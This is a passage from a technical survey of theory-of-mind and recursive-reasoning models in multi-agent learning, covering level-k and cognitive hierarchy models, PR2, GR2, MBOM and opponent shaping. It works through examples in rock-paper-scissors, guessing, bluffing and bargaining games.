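| Model | What the agent learns | How it chooses | If no explanation fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| de Weerd and colleagues | A recent success rate for each order of prediction | Mixes the predictions into its zero-order belief | Returns to zero-order play |
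| Yoshida and colleagues | The probability of each order up to a limit | Responds to the most probable order | Responds to the least bad one |
| Devaine and colleagues | The probability of each lower order, and how the opponent learns | Weights all the predictions | Favours the least bad one |

Confidence also adapts faster than the beliefs of Yoshida and colleagues' agents when the opponent changes how deeply it reasons, because those agents assume that their partner's order is fixed and give every past move equal weight. They could allow for a small chance of a switch after each move, as some versions of Bayesian policy reuse do. An agent could also include random play among its hypotheses, so that it has an alternative when every order predicts badly.

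### Cheaper ways to reason about beliefs

Replacing nested models with a list of known policies also saves computation. In *Bayes-Adaptive Monte-Carlo Planning for Type-Based Reasoning in Large Partially Observable Environments*, Schwartz and Kurniawati give their agent a joint belief about the physical state, the other players' policies and everything that has happened so far. The agent plans by simulating possible continuations. They tested the method in games with up to four players and about $10^{14}$ states.

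This agent has no explicit beliefs about beliefs, but the opponent policies on its list can depend on the whole history of play. A fictitious player is such a policy, so the agent could learn to exploit one if its designers listed it. The agent can't handle opponents that aren't listed, including familiar learners that start from different beliefs.

*A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind* presents its Poisson model of reasoning levels as a computable kind of interactive POMDP. The agent starts with a Gamma distribution over the average level, with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$. After $m$ rounds in which the opponent plays at levels $k_1, \dots, k_m$, the estimated average is

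$$\hat\lambda = \frac{\alpha + k_1 + \dots + k_m}{\beta + m}$$

With $\alpha = 4$ and $\beta = 2$, the agent initially expects an average level of 2. After seeing levels 1, 0 and 1, it lowers this to 1.2. The formula requires the agent to know which level the opponent used in each round, but different levels often choose the same action. To choose an action, the agent calculates the long-run value of each option for every possible opponent level, as if it knew that level was the true one, then averages over the levels. This is much easier than solving a POMDP, but it assigns no value to an action that only helps identify the opponent. The paper reports no experiments.

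*Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (2025) keeps one set of beliefs for the agent and another for the other player. The agent predicts what the other player would do given that player's beliefs, updates both sets to reflect the expected consequences, and then evaluates its own actions. This takes less computation than tracking every belief the other player might hold, but it has the same weakness as any single estimate. The method is also designed for cooperation.

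*The Theory of Mind Utility* (2026) keeps explicit nesting but limits both its depth and the number of branches. If the agent can reason to depth $S_1$ and thinks the other player can reason to depth $S_i$, it models that player to depth $\min(S_1, S_i)$. For example, an agent with a depth of 2 models the other player to depth 2 even if it thinks that player's depth is 5. This prevents an infinite regress, but the agent may mispredict players that reason more deeply than it can.

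Tasha Kim drops nesting in *Geometric Belief Spaces for Robust Multi-Agent Belief Dynamics*, published in the workshop proceedings *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026). Each agent's belief about the world is a point in a geometric space, and agents move their beliefs towards those of their neighbours and towards what they observe. With 40 agents, an update took about 1.2 milliseconds, 17 times faster than a method with two levels of nesting. In a search task with 15 agents, Kim's method succeeded in 80% of episodes and the nested method in 70%. Each method ran for only ten episodes, so this difference could easily be due to chance. Averaging everyone's beliefs also succeeded in 80%, and its running time grew more slowly with the number of agents.

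Kim's method did outperform simple averaging when 40% of the observations were deliberately misleading. On average, 95% of its agents chose the correct option, compared with 76% for averaging. Kim did not run the nested method on this task, and leaves competitive games to future work. The method would need major changes for such games, because its agents share their beliefs and do not estimate what an opponent expects them to do.

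*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) avoids a finite limit on nesting by having each agent predict its own actions together with everything else. The agent assigns probabilities to complete descriptions of the world, which include itself and the other players. If the true description is among them, the agent's predictions converge to the truth, even when the other players are learning about it in the same way. However, the agent's hypotheses must include an opponent whose own hypotheses include the agent. The paper solves this circularity with a reflective oracle, a mathematical device that answers questions about programs that consult the same oracle.

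In theory, these agents can reason about each other to infinite depth without storing a separate belief for each order. But the method is impractical because the agents start with a distribution over all computable worlds, which no computer can calculate exactly. Their choices can also differ from ordinary best responses. An agent that plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself treats its own choice as evidence of what the copy will do, so it can choose to cooperate.

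## Level-k models and recursive reasoning in reinforcement learning

Level-k models avoid infinite nesting by starting from a fixed naive rule. A level-0 player follows this rule, a level-1 player plays a best response to level 0, a level-2 player plays a best response to level 1, and so on. Every player above level 0 therefore assumes that everyone else reasons exactly one level below them.

### The guessing game

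Suppose many players each choose a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to half the average. Level-0 players choose at random, so their guesses average 50. A level-1 player expects this average and guesses 25. A level-2 player expects everyone else to guess 25, and so guesses 12.5. A level-$k$ player guesses $50/2^k$. As $k$ increases, the guesses approach zero, the game's only Nash equilibrium, but no finite level reaches it.

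Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, proposed a variant in which players expect a mixture of all the lower levels. The share of the population that takes $k$ steps of reasoning follows a Poisson distribution with mean $\lambda$:

$$f(k) = \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!}$$

A step-$k$ player knows the relative sizes of the groups below it but ignores players at step $k$ or higher. It therefore thinks the share of step-$h$ players, for $h < k$, is $f(h)$ divided by $f(0) + \dots + f(k-1)$. With $\lambda = 1.5$, a step-2 player thinks 40% of the others are at step 0 and 60% are at step 1. It expects an average of $0.4 \times 50 + 0.6 \times 25 = 35$ and guesses 17.5.

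| Level or step | Guess in the level-k model | Guess in the cognitive hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 17.5 |
| 3 | 6.25 | 14.8 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 13.8 |

In the cognitive hierarchy, the guesses level off at about 13.3, which is half of this population's actual average. Deeper thinkers ignore less of the population, so their beliefs are more accurate and they gain almost nothing from another step. In the level-k model, deeper thinkers would do worse in the same population, because a level-4 player, for example, ignores everyone except level 3.

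Camerer and colleagues chose the Poisson distribution because the ratio $f(k)/f(k-1) = \lambda/k$ falls as $k$ rises, which reflects the idea that limited working memory makes each further step harder. The distribution also has only one parameter to estimate, $\lambda$, and they suggest 1.5 as a reasonable value for many games. If $\lambda$ is much larger than $k$, a step-$k$ player thinks that nearly everyone else is at step $k-1$, so the level-k model is a limiting case of theirs.

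### Levels and orders of theory of mind

A ToM-0 agent resembles a level-1 player, not a level-0 player. Both predict the opponent's action without attributing beliefs to the opponent and play the best response to that prediction, whereas a level-0 player makes no prediction. A ToM-1 agent that fully trusts its first-order prediction resembles a level-2 player, since both expect the opponent to predict their play and respond to that prediction.

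The agents of de Weerd and colleagues match level-k models most closely when they learn fast. In rock-paper-scissors, fast learners respond only to the latest move, as if a naive player always repeated its last move.

The important difference is that a level-1 player bases its forecast on a fixed assumption, while a ToM-0 agent bases its forecast on the opponent's past moves. Suppose a level-1 player assumes that naive players choose rock, but its opponent always plays scissors. The level-1 player chooses paper and loses every round, because nothing in the model changes its assumption. A ToM-0 agent soon expects scissors and switches to rock.

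A fixed starting point makes more sense in a game played only once, because players have no history to learn from. *Cognitive Hierarchy*, a later test of the Poisson model, describes its purpose as predicting one-shot play and the initial conditions of repeated games. After one round of the guessing game, players have better evidence than the average of 50 expected from random guesses. If the first average was 30, a ToM-0 player would guess 15 next, whatever a level-0 player might do.

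The models also differ in how they treat the opponent's depth of reasoning. A level-3 player always assumes that its opponent is at level 2, and a step-3 player always assumes the same mixture of lower-step opponents. De Weerd and colleagues' agents instead learn which order of prediction to trust. Yoshida and colleagues' agents infer an opponent's level from its moves, which works only if players at different levels choose different moves.

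### Levels that choose the same move

Rock-paper-scissors needs a more specific level-0 rule than the guessing game does. If level-0 players choose at random, every action earns a level-1 player zero on average. If the level-1 player breaks this tie at random, so will every higher level, and all levels play the equilibrium strategy. To get distinct predictions, the model can instead assume that level 0 always plays rock. Level 1 then plays paper, level 2 scissors and level 3 rock, and the cycle repeats.

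| Agent's level | Against level 0 (rock) | Against level 1 (paper) | Against level 2 (scissors) | Against level 3 (rock) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (paper) | win | tie | loss | win |
| 2 (scissors) | loss | win | tie | loss |
| 3 (rock) | tie | loss | win | tie |

An agent that watches its opponent play rock a thousand times still can't tell whether the opponent is at level 0 or level 3. Both levels play rock, so the agent can predict the next move, but the ambiguity matters if the agent uses its estimate of the level elsewhere. In the guessing game, level 0 would choose 50 on average and level 3 would choose 6.25. Researchers who want to measure levels therefore need games in which the levels act differently. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) studies such games.

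A mixture of levels can stop the cycle. With $\lambda = 1.5$, a step-2 player expects rock with probability 0.4 and paper with probability 0.6. Paper has an expected payoff of 0.4 and scissors only 0.2, so the player chooses paper, as a step-1 player does. Every player from step 3 upwards plays scissors. Camerer and colleagues preferred mixtures for a similar reason. In a game where firms decide whether to enter a market, the pure level-k model makes odd and even levels follow opposite rules, which they considered implausible.

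### PR2: predicting a response to each action

In reinforcement learning, an agent has to learn the value of its actions as well as reason about its opponent. *Probabilistic Recursive Reasoning for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wen, Yang et al., 2019) combines the two in a method called PR2. Before choosing an action, a PR2 agent predicts how the opponent would respond to each action the agent might take. It reasons as if the opponent knew the agent's action, and has no separate estimate of what the opponent expects.

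The agent learns $Q(s, a, a_{\text{opp}})$, its own expected return when the two players choose $a$ and $a_{\text{opp}}$ in state $s$. It then calculates the opponent's response $\rho$ and the value $\bar Q$ of each of its own actions:

$$\rho(a_{\text{opp}} \mid s, a) = \frac{\exp Q(s, a, a_{\text{opp}})}{\sum_{a'} \exp Q(s, a, a')}, \qquad \bar Q(s,a) = \sum_{a_{\text{opp}}} \rho(a_{\text{opp}} \mid s, a)\, Q(s, a, a_{\text{opp}})$$

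The formula for $\rho$ uses the agent's $Q$, not the opponent's, so PR2 predicts that the opponent will favour whatever is best for the agent. It uses the agent's $Q$ because its derivation treats joint behaviour as more probable the more reward it earns, and the agent observes only its own rewards.

This assumption helps when the players' interests coincide. In a stag hunt, for example, the players might earn 4 each if both hunt stag and 2 each if both hunt hare. If only one hunts stag, that player earns 1 and the other earns 3. Against a partner that chooses at random, stag and hare are both worth 2.5. PR2's formula gives the partner a 95% chance of joining a stag hunt, so the agent values stag at 3.86, compared with 2.73 for hare.

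In a zero-sum game the same formula is far too optimistic. A rock-paper-scissors agent would expect its opponent to lose 67% of the time, tie 24% and win 9%, whichever action the agent chose, so it would value every action at 0.58. Because the error is the same for all three actions, it doesn't affect which one the agent prefers, but in other games it can. If beating scissors with rock were worth 5 points instead of 1, the agent would value rock at 4.95 and favour it heavily, and a sensible opponent would respond with paper.

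As an alternative for small games, the PR2 paper estimates $\rho$ from how often the opponent has chosen each action when the agent chose $a$. This method doesn't require assuming that the opponent is helpful. However, when both players move simultaneously, the opponent can't react to an action it hasn't seen, so the counts can't reveal such a reaction.

Wen and colleagues proved that PR2's value updates converge when copies of the algorithm play each other in a symmetric game whose only equilibrium is either the best outcome for everyone or a saddle point. PR2 reached the equilibrium in a two-action game where ordinary gradient learning circles it. In a game with shared rewards where the players started near a local optimum worth 0, PR2 found the global optimum worth 10, while almost every other method got stuck.

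In competitive tasks, PR2 beat most of the other methods but lost to MADDPG, which trains with access to every player's policy. PR2 did particularly badly in a task where two agents try to keep an adversary from learning which landmark is their target. Wen and colleagues suggest that MADDPG had learned PR2's deceptive strategy during training. PR2's optimistic model of its opponents may also have contributed.

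Researchers still use PR2. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adapts it to discrete actions and keeps the response formula, but acknowledges that its predictions need not match what opponents do.

### GR2: building higher levels

*Modelling Bounded Rationality in Multi-Agent Interactions by Generalized Recursive Reasoning* (Wen, Yang and Wang, 2019) extended PR2 to any number of levels. Its method, GR2, starts from a naive policy, usually random. To find its level-$k$ action, the agent imagines its own action at level $k-2$, predicts the opponent's level-$(k-1)$ response, and responds to that. In GR2-L, the opponent is always exactly one level below the agent.

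Another version, GR2-M, weights the levels with a Poisson distribution, with $\lambda = 1.5$ in the main experiments. The paper's text describes a best response to a mixture of lower levels, as in the cognitive hierarchy, but its formula averages the agent's own policies for levels 0 to $k$. The two can give quite different results. In the rock-paper-scissors hierarchy that starts from rock, scissors is the best response to an opponent at level 0, 1 or 2 with Poisson weights, and earns 0.14 a round. The averaged policy for levels 0 to 3 plays rock 37% of the time, paper 36% and scissors 27%, and loses 0.01 a round against the same opponent.

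GR2 learns with a soft actor-critic, which trains one network, the critic, to estimate returns and another, the actor, to choose actions. "Soft" means that the agent also gets a bonus for keeping its choices random, which encourages exploration. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agent plays its level-$k$ policy and stores the state, both players' actions, its reward and the next state.
2. It takes stored states and works up from the naive policy to level $k$, alternating between its own responses and the opponent's predicted ones.
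3. It moves the critic's estimate towards the reward plus the estimated value of the next state.
4. It adjusts the actor towards actions that the critic values highly, and the opponent model towards PR2's response formula.

GR2 saves computation by passing a single action between the intermediate levels instead of a full distribution, and by reusing the same networks at different levels. Unlike a level-k library, it therefore doesn't store a separate policy for each level. GR2 also inherits PR2's optimistic opponent model, and none of its published test games is zero-sum.

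In the guessing game, GR2 came closer to the equilibrium than PR2 and the five other methods when each method played against copies of itself:

| Target and number of players | Equilibrium | GR2-L, levels 1, 2 and 3 | PR2 | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 of the average, 2 players | 0 | 0.0, 0.0, 0.0 | 4.4 | 7.1 to 18.6 |
| 0.7 of the average, 10 players | 0 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.0 | 9.8 | 8.7 to 30.2 |
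| 1.1 of the average, 10 players | 100 | 92.2, 94.2, 99.0 | 64.0 | 52.2 to 87.5 |

Reaching the equilibrium is an odd measure of success for a method meant to handle opponents that don't play it. If the others in a large group average 30 and the target is 0.7 of the average, the best guess is 21, while the equilibrium guess is zero. A more relevant test paired each GR2 agent with six methods in the two-player game, and GR2-M did best. More levels didn't always help. At level 4, GR2-L's learning became much noisier and failed to converge.

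Wen and colleagues also explain why looking ahead can help learners settle down. Let $x$ and $y$ be the distances of two players' probabilities from their equilibrium values. In the two-action game that PR2 also solved, gradient learning gives $\dot x = -2y$ and $\dot y = 2x$, where the dots denote rates of change, so the players circle the equilibrium forever. A player that anticipates a small step $\zeta$ in its opponent's learning follows these equations instead:

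$$\dot x = -2y - 4\zeta x, \qquad \dot y = 2x - 4\zeta y$$

The extra terms pull both players towards the equilibrium. With $\zeta = 0.1$, their distance from it halves about every 1.7 units of time. The proof covers two-player, two-action games with a mixed equilibrium, and it requires both players to look ahead. It doesn't show that a learner can exploit a lower-level opponent.

### Whether higher levels are better

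The GR2 paper states as a corollary that higher-level strategies weakly dominate lower-level ones, meaning that they never do worse, whatever the opponent plays, and sometimes do better. Rock-paper-scissors is a counterexample. If level 1 plays paper, level 2 plays scissors and level 3 plays rock, so level 2 beats level 1 but level 3 loses to it. No action in the game weakly dominates another, so no level can weakly dominate a level that plays a different action.

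The corollary has no proof of its own. It follows a proposition that if the agents play pure strategies and one level has reached a Nash equilibrium, all higher levels will play that equilibrium too. Camerer and colleagues had already proved this for the cognitive hierarchy. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a level-1 player defects, and so does every higher-level player. Rock-paper-scissors has no equilibrium in pure strategies, so the proposition never applies to it.

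Even when the condition holds, the proposition implies only that the higher levels play alike, not that they outperform the lower ones. In the half-the-average game, if a large group of level-0 players averages 50, the target is 25. A level-1 player hits it, while a level-3 player misses by 18.75 and an equilibrium player misses by 25.

The definitions do imply a weaker claim, that level $k$ does at least as well as level $k-2$ against a level-$(k-1)$ opponent, because level $k$ is a best response to that opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, level 2 loses to level 3 but beats level 1. GR2 applies this comparison in training by adding a term that measures how much the level-$k$ action improves on the level-$(k-2)$ action. As printed, the algorithm would reduce this improvement instead of increasing it, presumably because of a sign error. The term improved learning in the guessing game, and its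 use doesn't depend on the corollary.

### MBOM: imagining how the opponent will adapt

PR2 and GR2 reason with networks that stay fixed after training. *Model-Based Opponent Modeling* criticises both for this, because a fixed agent can't adjust to an unfamiliar opponent during play. Its method, MBOM, keeps updating its opponent models and uses a learned model of the environment to simulate what the opponent might do next.

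MBOM begins with a level-0 model that imitates the opponent's observed actions. The agent simulates its own response to this model, then searches for the opponent's best reply by trying random sequences of actions in the environment model. It trains a copy of the level-0 model on these replies to get a level-1 model, and repeats the process for higher levels. The agent must know or learn the opponent's rewards to do this.

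Suppose the opponent has been playing rock. The level-0 model predicts rock, and the agent would respond with paper. The imagined opponent then switches to scissors, the level-1 prediction. The agent would respond to scissors with rock, so the level-2 prediction is paper. Each of MBOM's levels therefore corresponds to two best-response steps in a level-k model. In practice, each adjustment moves the model only part of the way towards the new response.

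The agent weights these predictions by how well each model fits the opponent's recent moves. If the opponent stays with rock, the level-0 model keeps most of the weight. If the opponent switches to scissors, the level-1 model gains weight immediately, before the agent has collected enough new data to retrain its level-0 model.

*Model-Based Opponent Modeling* tested this in a football game where the agent is a goalkeeper and the opponent a shooter. Some shooters had a fixed policy, some continued learning, and some predicted the goalkeeper's actions and chose their own accordingly:

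| Method | Against fixed shooters | Against learning shooters | Against predicting shooters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBOM | 59.5% | 51.3% | 64.2% |
| Meta-MAPG | 44.4% | 36.6% | 31.1% |
| PPO | 40.6% | 21.5% | 25.8% |

PPO is a standard single-agent algorithm, and Meta-MAPG trains an agent to adapt to opponents that are learning. In a further test, MBOM without its imagined policies did about as well against fixed opponents, but worse against opponents that learned or predicted. The predicting shooters have something like a zero-order belief about the goalkeeper, so this result is evidence that modelling an opponent's response can help in a complex game.

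MBOM still doesn't represent what the opponent believes. Its imagined opponent responds to the agent's simulated policy, while a real opponent might respond to an outdated forecast of that policy. More levels let the mixture cover more possible opponents, but errors can accumulate because each model builds on the one before it.

### Updating the average level

In GR2, the Poisson mean stays fixed during play. The Gamma update in *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind* changes it after each round. The calculation is simple because the density of a Gamma distribution is proportional to $\lambda^{\alpha-1}e^{-\beta\lambda}$, and observing a level-$k$ player multiplies it by a term proportional to $\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}$:

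$$\lambda^{\alpha-1}e^{-\beta\lambda} \times \lambda^k e^{-\lambda} = \lambda^{\alpha+k-1}e^{-(\beta+1)\lambda}$$

The result is another Gamma distribution, a property called conjugacy, so the agent needs to store only two numbers. If it starts with Gamma(3, 2) and observes levels 1, 2 and 2, the distribution becomes Gamma(8, 5). The mean rises from 1.5 to 1.6, and the standard deviation falls from 0.87 to 0.57, so the agent is more certain.

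In rock-paper-scissors, the agent can't always tell which level to count. If it starts with Gamma(3, 2) and sees rock, the mean falls to 1 if it counts this as level 0, but rises to 2 if it counts it as level 3. It could instead consider every level that plays rock. Level 0 then has a 71% probability and level 3 has 26%, with higher levels making up the rest, and the new mean is 1.32. This correction makes the method more complicated, because the exact distribution is now a mixture of several Gamma distributions.

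The paper gives two ways to build the policies. If each level responds only to the level below, the agent can calculate all the policies once and update only their probabilities. If each level responds to a Poisson mixture, a change in $\lambda$ alters the best responses, so the agent has to recalculate the policies whenever it updates its belief. Both produce strategies for the whole game, whereas GR2's recursion finds a best response one action at a time.

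### Choosing a response when the level is uncertain

Even an agent that estimates levels well may not do best by responding one level higher. If the guessing-game population is half level 0 and half level 1, the average guess is 37.5 and the best guess is half that, 18.75, which no player in the level-k model would choose.

*Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* found a related problem in a game where two pursuers chase an evader among obstacles that often hide it from view. The pursuers have nine trained policies, one for each level the evader might use, and choose among them at every step.

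Some pursuers used a trained classifier to identify the evader's level and then used the matching response. Others used reinforcement learning to choose whichever policy led to the highest return. The pursuers using reinforcement learning got returns 11.2% higher than those with the better classifier and 19.8% higher than those with a classifier trained on fixed pairs of policies. They often didn't use the matching response, and late in the game they chose it no more often than chance.

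Pursuers that use the matching response from the start have win rates 32% higher on average than those that use the alternatives. But each policy was trained on games it had played from the start, so pursuers that switch policies partway through can reach positions that rarely came up in the matching response's training. When the experimenters revealed the evader's true level during a game, pursuers that switched to the matching response did worse the later they received the information. If the delay was long enough, they did worse than the return-based pursuers, which never learned the level.

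Bayes-ToMoP avoids this problem by keeping one policy for a whole episode, at the cost of reacting more slowly.

### How the models compare

| Model | What the belief is about | How it changes | What the agent must know | What the agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| de Weerd and colleagues' agents | The opponent's next action and, at higher orders, what the opponent expects | Smoothing towards observed actions, with a success rate for each order of prediction | Both players' payoffs, and their actions after each round | The action with the highest value under the integrated belief |
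| Bayes-ToMoP | The opponent's current policy, and the policy it expects from the agent | Bayes' rule applied to returns, with confidence based on the win rate | Both policy libraries, performance models and the opponent's payoffs | A policy for the next episode |
| Interactive POMDPs | The physical state together with possible models of the opponent, including its beliefs | Bayes' rule, including a simulation of the opponent's own updates | The rules of the game, how each player observes it, and a prior over models | The first action of the best plan |
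| Level-k | The behaviour of an opponent one level below | It stays fixed | The naive behaviour and both players' payoffs | A best response to the level below |
| GR2 | The opponent's response at each lower level | Network training, then fixed during play | Its own rewards and both players' actions during training, and the maximum level | An action drawn from its highest-level policy or from a mixture of levels |

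## Opponents who reason more deeply: manipulation and safe play

De Weerd and colleagues' agents, Bayes-ToMoP and level-k players all stop nesting beliefs at some finite depth. This exposes them to an objection with three premises:

1. An agent that reasons to a finite order and always plays its best response follows a fixed rule. Its starting beliefs, settings and past observations determine its next choice.
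2. An opponent that reasons one order deeper has this rule inside its own model of the agent, so it can calculate the choice in advance.
3. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, every action has a reply that beats it.

Therefore, for any finite order of reasoning, some opponent can beat the agent in every round. Adding an order only gives the agent a different rule, which an opponent reasoning one order deeper can predict.

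The agent can't solve this by adding the deeper opponent to its list of models. As Alon and colleagues explain, that opponent's reasoning already contains a model of the agent. To represent the opponent, the agent would need a model of itself as the opponent sees it, which a hierarchy built from the bottom up can't include.

### A second-order opponent against a first-order agent

In the short match described earlier, a first-order agent with a learning speed of 0.8 learned to beat a zero-order opponent, and its confidence reached 0.99 by round 4. Suppose a second-order opponent that knows the agent's beliefs takes over at this point:

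| Round | Agent's zero-order forecast | Agent's first-order prediction | Agent plays | Opponent plays | Result for the agent | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | paper | rock | paper | scissors | loss | 0.20 |
| 6 | scissors | scissors | rock | paper | loss | 0.04 |
| 7 | paper | paper | scissors | rock | loss | 0.01 |
| 8 | rock | rock | paper | scissors | loss | 0.00 |

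In round 5, the agent has just played scissors, so it predicts that the opponent will play rock, and it plays paper. The opponent anticipates this and plays scissors. The agent's confidence then collapses, as it should, but the agent keeps losing. Because the opponent's last move beat the agent's last move, the agent expects the same move again whether it extrapolates from the opponent's play or predicts the move that would beat its own. Falling back to zero-order play therefore doesn't change its prediction.

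A third-order agent would have expected scissors in round 5 and played rock. A fourth-order opponent would have expected that and played paper.

The second premise is hard to satisfy, because to predict Bayes-ToMoP-1 the opponent would have to reproduce both of the agent's beliefs, all its earlier predictions and the win rate that sets its confidence. A wrong guess about the starting beliefs could throw off the whole calculation. In de Weerd and colleagues' simulations, where the players were built alike, the advantage of reasoning one order deeper was already small at the third order.

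The first premise fails if the agent randomises. In rock-paper-scissors, no opponent can exploit an agent that plays the equilibrium strategy, even if the opponent knows the agent's probabilities. The objection therefore applies to agents that always play a best response, however deeply they reason, but not to every agent that reasons to a finite depth.

### Choosing actions for their effect on beliefs

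A deeper player can do more than predict. It can also choose its actions to give the other player a false belief. Alon and colleagues demonstrate this with a zero-sum game in which chance picks one of two payoff tables and keeps it for 12 rounds. The column player never knows which table is in use. Suppose the row player does. These are the row player's payoffs:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
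| First table, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| First table, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Second table, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Second table, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The players see each other's actions but learn their payoffs only at the end. A naive row player chooses top in the first table and bottom in the second, because those rows are never worse. A zero-order column player can therefore infer the table from this choice and pick the column that gives the row player nothing.

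A first-order row player exploits this inference by playing bottom when the first table is in use. The column player concludes that the second table is in use, chooses left, and loses 4 points a round.

Bluffing lowers the row player's expected payoff in the first round. The column player has no evidence yet and might choose any column, so top earns the row player 2 on average and bottom only 0.67. But over the other 11 rounds, the bluff earns 44, while honest play earns nothing. A row player that considered only the current round would choose top and reveal its secret. Bayes-ToMoP-1 also considers only the current round. In the simulations, where both players' choices were slightly random, the bluffing player finished about 7 points a round ahead of its victim.

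A second-order column player recognizes the bluff. It predicts that a first-order row player would choose bottom in the first table, so it chooses right and gains 2 points a round. The row player has no model of an opponent that recognizes the bluff, so it attributes the surprising choices to randomness and keeps bluffing.

### Opponent shaping and LOLA

Researchers call it opponent shaping when a learning agent takes into account how its behaviour will change another learner. The best-known method, LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness), dates from 2018. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the parameters of the two players' policies, and $V_1$ and $V_2$ their expected returns. As Sane and colleagues describe it, a LOLA agent improves its return as it will be after the opponent's next learning step:

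$$\nabla_{\theta_1} V_1(\theta_1,\, \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2), \qquad \Delta\theta_2 = \alpha\,\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2(\theta_1, \theta_2)$$

The size of the step $\Delta\theta_2$ depends on $\theta_1$, so the agent can influence what the opponent learns. In the two-action game used to explain GR2, a player that anticipates its opponent's step but treats it as fixed follows $\dot x = -2y - 4\zeta x$. If the player also accounts for its own influence on the step, as in the formula above, the last term becomes $-8\zeta x$, which doubles the pull towards the equilibrium.

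LOLA requires knowing how the opponent learns. It also requires second derivatives involving both players' parameters, which take a lot of computation when the policies are large neural networks.

### Shaping beliefs with D-BOS

Sane and colleagues' method, Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping (D-BOS), shapes the opponent's belief about the agent's hidden role instead of the opponent's parameters. A belief over two roles needs only one number, whereas a network may have millions of parameters. The method assumes that the agent's policy affects the opponent's actions only through this belief, so shaping the belief is enough to shape the opponent's behaviour.

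To calculate its influence on the belief, the agent needs a version of Bayes' rule that it can differentiate. Let $b_t$ be the observer's belief at time $t$, and let $\ell_t$ list the logarithms of the probabilities that each role would have taken the agent's latest action. Then

$$b_{t+1} = \text{softmax}(\ell_t + \log b_t)$$

The softmax function exponentiates each entry and divides by the sum of the results. Each entry is the log-likelihood plus the log-prior, so exponentiating it gives the likelihood times the prior, and dividing by the sum completes Bayes' rule. In the earlier Avalon example, traitors take the observed action 20% of the time and loyal players 80%, so with an even prior the entries are $\log 0.2 + \log 0.5$ and $\log 0.8 + \log 0.5$. Exponentiating gives 0.1 and 0.4, and dividing by their sum gives the same 20% chance that the player is a traitor.

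The derivative of a role's probability $b$ with respect to its own log-likelihood is $b(1-b)$, which is 0.16 here. If traitors took the action 22% of the time instead of 20%, the observer's suspicion would therefore be about 21.5%. The agent can make this kind of calculation for every parameter of its policy, because the policy network takes the role as an input and supplies the likelihoods.

D-BOS chains $k$ of these updates. A critic network learns to estimate the agent's future reward from its observation and the observers' beliefs at the end of the chain. The agent works backwards through all $k$ updates to find how a small change in its policy would affect those beliefs and the reward. It adds the resulting gradient to PPO's ordinary updates.

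The agent's influence fades as observers become certain. If it takes the same action three times, the suspicion falls to 20%, then 5.9%, then 1.5%, and the derivative falls from 0.16 to 0.055 to 0.015. Sane and colleagues keep beliefs away from zero by mixing in a small uniform distribution. BPR+ similarly sets a minimum belief.

Errors also build up as the agent looks further ahead. If its log-likelihoods are off by at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, then after $k$ steps its estimate of the observer's belief can be off by up to $2k\varepsilon$, summed over all roles. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, this bound is 0.1 after one step and 0.5 after five.

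Sane and colleagues tested D-BOS in three games. In Avalon, the agent was one of two spies among five players. In Rescue-the-General, it tried to kill a general before another team could rescue him. In a coin-collecting game, its role changed at random every episode. The table gives win rates for the first two games and average returns for the third, with standard errors. BBM, an earlier method, rewards the agent for each action that hides its role.

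| Method | Avalon | Rescue-the-General | Coin game |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 34.3% ± 3.2 | 10.1% ± 4.2 | −4.96 ± 0.15 |
| BBM | 24.3% ± 9.8 | 4.7% ± 1.1 | −5.31 ± 0.29 |
| D-BOS, 1 step | 36.3% ± 11.0 | 18.5% ± 7.3 | −5.00 ± 0.25 |
| D-BOS, 3 steps | 42.3% ± 8.8 | 20.5% ± 13.8 | −5.01 ± 0.20 |
| D-BOS, 5 steps | 41.3% ± 3.9 | 6.6% ± 1.6 | −4.23 ± 0.85 |
| D-BOS, 1 step, separate view for each observer | 55.7% ± 4.8 | – | – |
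| D-BOS, 3 steps, separate view for each observer | 50.7% ± 1.2 | – | – |

The only clear gain is in Avalon, when the agent estimates what each observer can see instead of assuming that everyone shares its own view. All three training runs of the one-step version beat the best PPO run. The evidence for looking several steps ahead is weaker. When the agent estimated each observer's view separately, looking one step ahead worked better than looking three steps ahead, and in Rescue-the-General the standard error for three steps is larger than the improvement over PPO.

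BBM did worse than PPO on average in all three games, which suggests that hiding one's role at every opportunity is a poor strategy, even for a spy. Sane and colleagues did not compare D-BOS with LOLA, which they considered too computationally demanding to run in these games. They tested each agent only against the players it had trained with, so its performance against unfamiliar players is unknown.

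### Detecting an opponent outside the agent's models

The shallower player can't work out what a deeper opponent is doing, but it may notice that none of its models fits the opponent's behavior. The ℵ-IPOMDP extends an interactive POMDP with a test for this mismatch and a fallback policy for when every model has failed.

Alon and colleagues mainly use a repeated bargaining game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender offers a receiver a share of one unit of money, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing. A zero-order receiver considers three kinds of sender, two that try to keep at least a minimum share and one that makes random offers. It refuses low offers from the first two kinds to get higher ones. A random sender can't be influenced, so the receiver accepts whatever it offers.

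A first-order sender therefore pretends to be random. It opens with a generous offer, which the self-interested senders would almost never make, and then offers very little. A random sender is as likely to make a run of low offers as any other particular sequence, so a receiver using Bayes' rule does not become suspicious. The deceptive sender keeps 40% to 70% more than the receiver expects.

The ℵ-IPOMDP compares the sender's behaviour with what each model would typically produce, using two tests:

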